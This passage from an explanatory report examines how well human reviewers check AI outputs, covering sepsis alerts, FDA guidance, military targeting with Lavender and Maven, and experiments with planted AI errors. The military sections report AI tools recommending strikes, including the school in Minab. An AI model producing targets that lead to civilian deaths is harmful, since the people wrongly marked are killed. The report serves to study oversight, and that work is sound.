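Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find each patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but did not make the remaining alerts much more accurate. Dutta and colleagues found that the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at very high thresholds.

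Even these results may make the model look better than it is. The four-site study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis went untreated. An alert may also have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a sepsis case, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. The Michigan study excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the patients became ill within the first hour, when no blood count was available yet and the model's scores are unreliable.

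### Why each hospital has to test the model

Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. The thresholds in the table show why it matters. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

The original version performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A likely reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill. The model may therefore be least useful at the hospitals with the most sepsis.

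Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version silently. From March to August 2024 the software scored every patient, but clinicians did not see the scores, so they could not influence treatment or the diagnoses used to judge the model. Dutta and colleagues could then work out how many alerts each threshold would have produced and how early. A threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits. A silent test cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts, so the hospital still has to measure that after it switches them on.

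### When the FDA treats an alert as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some decision support. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance that the FDA issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

The transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) lists four conditions that software must meet to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines, and use it to support recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

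To meet this last condition, the FDA recommends that a provider state the tool's purpose, the patients it is for and the information it needs. The provider should also explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, and the software should show what is known and unknown about each patient. A score of 7 alone would not be enough, because a nurse could examine the patient again but could not tell whether the 7 came from a worrying blood result or from antibiotics that a doctor had already ordered.

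A clinician also needs time to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now considers urgency as part of this condition and thinks software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from routine information, but the same tool remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

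By that reasoning, a model that predicts sepsis within six hours would be a device too. CITI Program, a training organisation, lists time-critical sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices under the guidance. But Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", so it is still open to dispute whether tools that give longer warnings are devices.

The review condition also applies to one recommendation at a time. A clinician might be able to check the basis of one alert in two minutes, but checking 35 to find one patient with sepsis would take more than an hour.

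## AI-generated targets in war and the time given to check them

Nobody can undo an air strike on the wrong person, so a human check on a target has to work before the attack. After other kinds of error, a court can make an insurer repay a family, or prosecutors can drop a charge against someone wrongly arrested. The best-known military cases are Israel's Lavender system and a US strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. In both, most of the evidence about the software comes from unnamed sources.

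### The reports about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described the Lavender system in *‘Lavender’*, an article for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His sources said the system was designed to mark every suspected member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as a potential bombing target.

An opinion column in Business Standard lists Lavender's reported inputs as municipal records, phone monitoring, a large face-recognition database, social media and location data. Lavender reportedly looked for patterns typical of militants, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Civilians may also do both in a war, for example after losing a phone or joining a neighbourhood group for news. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and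 had a reported accuracy of 90%.

Four of Abraham's six sources said that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men at one stage early in the war, according to a Guardian article that Ednews republished. +972 reports that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender and did not require officers to check its reasons thoroughly. Longreads (2024) cites one source who said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". That source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male.

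Nobody has publicly verified these figures. The sources agree, which is some evidence for them, but colleagues can repeat the same number without having checked it.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) denies that it uses AI to select targets autonomously. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It says that a person's presence in the database cannot be the only reason for treating him as a target. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

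The IDF acknowledges using another tool, Habsora ("the gospel"), to suggest buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate. But it told the Guardian, in a statement copied in the AI Incident Database, that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

If Lavender scored people as the sources say, that last denial is hard to accept. The accounts of human review may be easier to reconcile, because the IDF describes what its rules require and +972's sources describe what officers did. But +972 reports that the army itself gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, which would contradict the rules the IDF describes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of the process and that further checks follow.

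Records of how long each file stayed open and how many names analysts rejected would help settle the matter. The IDF's statement includes no such figures.

### What a 10% error rate would mean

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. That figure is not a death toll, because a marked person was not necessarily attacked, and it leaves out people who died because they were near a marked man. +972 reports that the army marked suspects' homes for possible strikes, and several sources told the Guardian that the army set in advance how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. The IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment for every strike.

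The calculation treats the reported 90% as a positive predictive value. That would be far higher than the newer sepsis model's, but here a person wrongly flagged can be killed. Under the rule given earlier for weighing false alarms against misses, a 90% probability would justify a strike only if killing a civilian were less than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alone. The laws of war do not let a commander rely on such a ratio. As Amnesty International points out, they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

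An average error rate of 10% can also include a much higher rate near the bottom of the list. Suppose 27,000 people had high scores and the system had wrongly marked 5% of them, or 1,350. The other 2,350 of the 3,700 mistakes would then be among the remaining 10,000 people, so nearly one in four of that group would be wrongly marked. A commander who lowers the threshold to get more targets adds people with even lower scores.

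The figure also depends on how "militant" is defined. Two analysts could disagree about whether Lavender had misclassified a man who once did paid work for Hamas. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that there is no indication of a process for correcting the model during use. Correcting it would be difficult anyway, because a strike can destroy the evidence that the model was wrong.

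### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds

In 20 seconds, a reviewer might read a name, look at a photograph or listen to part of a phone call. That is enough time to notice a gross mistake, such as a woman on a list of men. The reviewer could not also read a series of intercepted messages, find out whether a phone has changed hands, or look for evidence that Lavender did not use, so even one with no automation bias would have to trust the score.

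Checking that the target is male does not test whether he is a militant. A check reduces the error rate only if people wrongly marked as militants fail it more often than those rightly marked. Suppose all the real militants are men and 100 of the 3,700 wrongly marked people are women. Rejecting the women leaves 3,600 mistakes among 36,900 names, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.8%.

A longer check could catch many more mistakes. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each file and caught half of the mistakes without rejecting any real militants, 1,850 people would still be wrongly listed among the remaining 35,150 names, or about 5%.

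Checking 37,000 files at 20 seconds each takes 206 hours, or about a day for twenty reviewers working ten hours each. At ten minutes per file, the same reviewers would need a month. An army with enough trained analysts could therefore have done the longer check, though a militant may move or attack during the delay.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S.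 Strikes in Iran*, notes the mission's conclusion that the attackers had recklessly failed to verify the target, but argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the building had been part of a naval base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it soon had its own entrances. Images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on US coverage, US officials say that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database.

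The role of AI is less certain. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also proposed which unit should attack a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by EconoTimes, said that military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and that Maven recommended attacking it. They also said that some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

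In March, other officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, because if people left an old label in a database, Maven could process it as designed and still recommend a school as a target.

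凤凰网 reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. If both statements are accurate, Palantir and some users disagreed about what the tool was for, and those users relied on a check that Palantir had not promised.

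The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), however, cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". It is unclear from the report whether this platform was Maven. If the alerts were on the same screen as the recommendation, the reviewers had the information and failed to act on it, but if they were in another system, staff who relied on Maven may never have seen them.

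More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to get newer information. A reviewer could have studied the old record for an hour and still concluded that the site was a naval base. Specialists can compare old and new satellite images to find small changes, but Semafor reports that it is unclear whether anybody asked them to. According to Bloomberg's sources, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, partly because of staff cuts.

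The Pentagon's investigation could resolve much of this. In May the head of Central Command said it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By 23 October the Pentagon had not published it or announced a release date.

### The military case for speed and precision

Armies collect far more images and intercepted messages than analysts can read. The IDF argues that tools for cross-referencing them make analysis more precise and reduce mistakes. RUSI accepts that, in theory, machine learning could help analysts reach much more accurate decisions. Before the Minab strike, for example, a tool that searched both databases could have shown the 2019 note to the officers who approved the strike.

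Speed helps a military hit a missile launcher that may move within the hour. It could also protect civilians by leaving more time to check targets. Semafor reports that Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. If preparing a file used to take three hours and now takes five minutes, officers could add an hour of checking and still finish almost two hours sooner.

But commanders can also use the saved time to attack more targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times, however, reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 50 people ten hours.

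There is little public evidence that these tools have made strikes more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia, where the US military introduced it in December 2017. The investigation found that harm to civilians increased, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. As with the before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts, other changes could explain the result, such as more strikes or looser rules for approving them. Comparing similar strikes with and without Maven would be a better test, but it requires records of which strikes used Maven.

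Shabibi also describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severed the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the attack hit farm workers even though Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, because the detection gave the commander no evidence about who was inside.

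### Why rules for autonomous weapons can miss decision support

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

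Lavender and Maven, as their users describe them, do not meet that definition, because they inform a decision that a person makes. The missiles that hit the school in Minab went to a location that people had approved. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would therefore not have prevented that strike, or a bombing that an officer approved after 20 seconds. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He may well be right, but that person may have had no way to find out that the target was a school.

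The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argues that AI in armed conflict should support human decision-makers rather than replace them, and that people must keep control of decisions with serious consequences for human life. Its position covers both kinds of system.

The US House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

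Providers have also tried to set limits by contract. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Anthropic objected in February 2026 when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

Extending the directive would not by itself make reviews effective. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. A useful rule would have to specify what the reviewer must examine. For buildings, it could require a satellite image from the past year before approval, which would probably have exposed the mistake at Minab. A list of people is harder to check, because a recent photograph of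 a man does not show whether he is a militant.

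## Experiments on reviewers who are given wrong advice

Researchers place known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among correct ones to test whether reviewers judge an AI's output or simply follow it.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In an experiment in the summer of 2025, physicians in Pakistan, 44 in all, each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its answers. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

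*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 73.3% for the group with planted errors and 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. Graders scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis without knowing which group each physician was in. The adjusted gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with planted errors and 90.5% in the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

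These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in the other three.

The paper attributes the drop to automation bias, which is probably only part of the explanation. The comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, so a physician who rejected a wrong recommendation and worked alone would still have lacked that help. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the lack of correct advice, and separating the two would have required a third group without ChatGPT. Because every physician had 20 hours of training, the trial also can't show whether the training helped, only that it did not prevent the drop.

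Experience gives reviewers partial protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

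### A traffic light for doubtful advice

The Pakistani group then tried to help physicians match their scrutiny to each answer's reliability. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

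Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be slight or large.

The trial tested the two cues together, but the traffic light is more likely to have caused the improvement. Only the light could help a physician find the three bad recommendations, because it rated each case and was in effect a second opinion, while the benchmark figure was the same for every case. Some physicians may have checked a case more carefully after a warning, and others may simply have followed the light. Both responses raise the score as long as the light is right.

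The light may be right less often in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When mistakes arise naturally, models trained on similar text may share them, and the light would then approve a wrong answer.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI tool gets worse. They recruited 48 people, all described in the paper as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heart recordings, looked at pictures of the sound waves and classified each recording as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set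 its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the pictures also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Random guessing would have given 50%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

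Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly from set to set, so harder recordings do not explain the fall. In the last set, the AI was always wrong, so anyone who changed an answer to match it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The final accuracy of the group that classified first was 52% in that set, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first.

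The researchers had predicted that deciding first would help, but the experiment gives no evidence that it did. The 12.5-point gap is weak evidence that deciding first did harm, because it is less than twice its standard error of about seven points.

As the AI got worse, participants lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants blamed their own hearing, and that the 96% figure encouraged them to do so. The mismatched pictures cannot fully explain the loss of confidence, because confidence was already lower in the third set.

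The decline was much faster and more complete than in most real malfunctions, and every participant saw the four sets in the same order. Doctors on a ward could see the patient and check the pulse, history and other test results, but they would have less time and more interruptions, so the experiment could overestimate or underestimate how well they would perform.

### Why deciding first helped in one experiment and not in another

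A cognitive forcing step interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think, for example by having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine and aviation. Results were mixed even before the idea was applied to AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained in cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer diagnostic errors, but also a study in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

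The best-known evidence for forcing steps with AI comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the study, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to go through one of three forcing steps before seeing the suggestion: make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to remove.

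| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, but raised overall accuracy by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those questions should by itself have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. The averages imply that people with a forcing step did about five points worse when the AI was right, apparently because they also rejected more good suggestions.

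The results of the two experiments are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both, people who went through a forcing step and then received wrong advice did worse than people who received no advice. The results differ on whether the forcing step was better than showing the advice immediately, and there are several plausible reasons for this difference.

The meal experiment's benefit is an average over three designs, only one of which made people decide before seeing the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, but the groups were so small that they could easily have missed a real difference. The AI's errors were also easier to check than in the heart experiment. The AI failed by overlooking an ingredient, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could compare the list with the photograph. In the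 heart experiment, the recommendation was one word, "normal" or "abnormal", and participants could check it only by listening again to the same ambiguous sound.

A forcing step also had more room to improve results in the meal experiment. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it at once were right only 8% of the time, which suggests that many hardly looked at the plate. In the heart experiment, everyone had to play the recording, so a forcing step had less to add.

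Later work has not settled when forcing steps help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures and interventions, lists cognitive forcing among the interventions with positive effects, but finds mixed results overall and notes that researchers often ignore task difficulty. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The steps failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing steps on average. Their participants also liked and trusted the AI less in the conditions where they followed its mistakes less, so an organisation that chooses a design by staff satisfaction may choose one that leads staff to follow more of the AI's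 mistakes.

Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. An intervention that makes people suspicious of all advice can reduce over-reliance, but it only helps them reject bad advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three interventions on 400 people who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The interventions were a standing warning, highlighting uncertain words, and implying the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

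### What explanations do

People often treat an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent, when it should help them find the tool's mistakes. In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations with no forcing step did far worse than people without AI when the AI was wrong. A larger study published in the medical journal JAMA gave about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants a handful of cases, some with predictions from a systematically biased AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that their accuracy was 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

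The effect seems to depend on how easily the reader can check the explanation. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, if a sepsis alert pointed to a sharp rise in lactate, a nurse could look up the result in seconds, but a reader could not easily check a statement that similar patients needed 17 days in a nursing home, because the reader cannot see those patients.

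Links to sources can also make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones.

Chatbots could plausibly add to the problem because they write fluently and sound confident. The humanities grants offer examples of readable sentences that gave no reason for their labels. But *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that tested this effect directly. The ChatGPT trial did not test it, because both groups received equally fluent advice.

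The form of the output also matters. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. The flags may have done less damage because participants still had to decide for themselves what to do.

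### When following the tool is reasonable

Deferring to a good tool can be the best policy, so what looks like automation bias is not always a lapse. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly, an AI classifies 96% correctly, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Only the AI is right in 0.96 × 0.25, or 24%, of all cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.04 × 0.75, or 3%. A doctor who always defers to the AI will therefore be right in eight out of nine disagreements.

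If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, then by the same calculation the doctor is right in three out of four disagreements. Participants in the heart experiment who believed the 96% figure reasoned well, but that figure no longer applied.

This explains much of the result, but not all of it. With the accuracies in the example, the doctor and the AI would disagree on about three recordings in ten, rising to seven or eight once the AI was always wrong. A doctor who kept count would have strong evidence that something had changed. Yet most people who decided first did not report a change, even though they had their own answers to compare with the AI's.

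The meal experiment fits the rational account well. Someone who always accepted the AI's choice of ingredient would have been right on 75% of questions, compared with 57% for people with a forcing step and 42% for people working alone. Most participants would have answered better by trusting the AI more. But someone who always follows the tool corrects none of its errors, so deference can be sensible for the individual and still make the human check useless.

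Some of the effect may not be specific to AI, since people also tend to follow advice from other people. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study of senior hospital physicians, who adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them. In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. The physicians could not effectively filter out the bad advice, according to *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about the study. If the source of advice makes little difference, warnings about AI in particular may not help much.

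Doctors may also have a legal reason to defer to AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that a doctor who departs from an AI's advice is more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Participants in these experiments could not be sued for a wrong answer, so the results may understate the pressure to agree with it.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the laboratory results, although it matters elsewhere. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and the participants in the heart experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked, yet both groups followed wrong advice. A long record of good performance probably encourages deference. Dratsch and colleagues included ten correct mammogram suggestions for this purpose, but every radiologist received the same ten, so the study cannot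 show whether they had that effect. Testing this explanation would require comparing readers who had seen the tool succeed with others who had seen it fail.

### Why seeing the outcome may not be enough

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, report that physicians struggle to learn even from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes the two experiments. An AI had labelled patients with an invented disease as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not. The labels were wrong, because the treatment worked equally well in both groups. The doctors saw the results and still judged the treatment more effective for the patients labelled as sensitive. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors again failed to see that the AI was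 wrong.

DHInsights calls this "professional laziness", which seems unfair. Viñas attributes it partly to a causal illusion, the belief that one thing causes another when it does not. Lay people made the same mistake in an earlier study. The doctors could have formed this illusion because they followed the AI in recommending the treatment more often for patients labelled as sensitive. Suppose 70% of patients recover anyway, and a doctor treats 40 of the 50 patients labelled as sensitive and 10 of the 50 others. The doctor will see 28 recoveries after treatment in the first group and seven in the second. To see that the treatment did nothing, the doctor would have to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but the label is a reason to leave few of the "sensitive" patients untreated.

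### The professionals who ignored good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's research centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had worked or how much that person had repaid. 460 professionals decided alone, and 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The other 477 had advice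 from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, since participants followed both kinds of advice equally, and neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those with AI advice earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow even good advice from a machine. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2024) said that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

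The advice nevertheless changed who got the job or the loan. Participants without AI favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against both women and Italians. A reviewer who rejects most of a biased tool's advice can still pass on its bias if the advice they accept always favours the same group. For example, if advice changes five decisions in every hundred, and all five go from a woman to a man, an even split becomes 45 to 55.

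It's debatable how unreasonable the participants were. They never found out whether a choice had been right, and 13 who took part in later interviews and workshops asked for feedback and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which gave them a reason to follow the discriminatory model. The lending version of that model predicted repayment correctly in 92% of cases in the researchers' tests, against 85% for the fair version. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate set of people to test the models on. Advice can therefore be accurate and still wrong for an organisation to act on, so reviewers need to know which kind of error they are meant to catch.

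Algorithm aversion and automation bias may arise in different conditions, so the two findings need not contradict each other. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people turn to human advisers after seeing an AI make a mistake, even if the AI usually does better. They must first notice the mistake. Most people in the heart experiment never reported noticing the AI's decline, so they had little reason to turn against it. The hiring and lending professionals also had no results by which to judge the advice, but they had firm views about applicants before they saw it.

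### When a reviewer improves on the tool

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

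Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Let a be the share of cases that the tool gets right, r the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Then

final accuracy = a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × r

The reviewer improves on the tool only if r / h is greater than a / (1 − a). With a tool that is right 60% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. At 90% the ratio has to exceed 9, and at 99% it has to exceed 99. A doctor with the same skill could therefore improve on a mediocre tool and make an excellent one worse. As tools become more accurate, reviewers who help will be harder to find unless they have information that the tool lacks. (The formula counts all errors equally, whatever they cost.)

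In the first set of the heart experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants scored only 81% with its help. They must have rejected about 10% of its correct recommendations if they corrected none of the wrong ones, and about 21% if they corrected all of them. In the last three sets, they did better than the failing AI but worse than the unaided participants. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for a successful human check. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants did not meet the first standard when the AI was mostly right, or the second when it was failing.

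AI help can be worthwhile even when it causes some new errors. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians used written scan reports to classify deposits in patients' neck arteries. With an AI model's help, they made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings changed from right to wrong with AI, often because the report was ambiguous or the case fell between two categories.

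Some reviewers catch most of a tool's mistakes. In a randomised trial, general cardiologists worked on complex cases with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the cardiologists usually identified such mistakes, and that the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% leaves out any hallucinations the cardiologists failed to notice. Many of the reported mistakes were easy to check. In one, the model described an abnormality that a cardiologist could see was missing from the patient's heart scan report. When a cardiologist asked about a hallucination, the model generally corrected it.

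## Breast screening and AI Consult, two designs tested on patients

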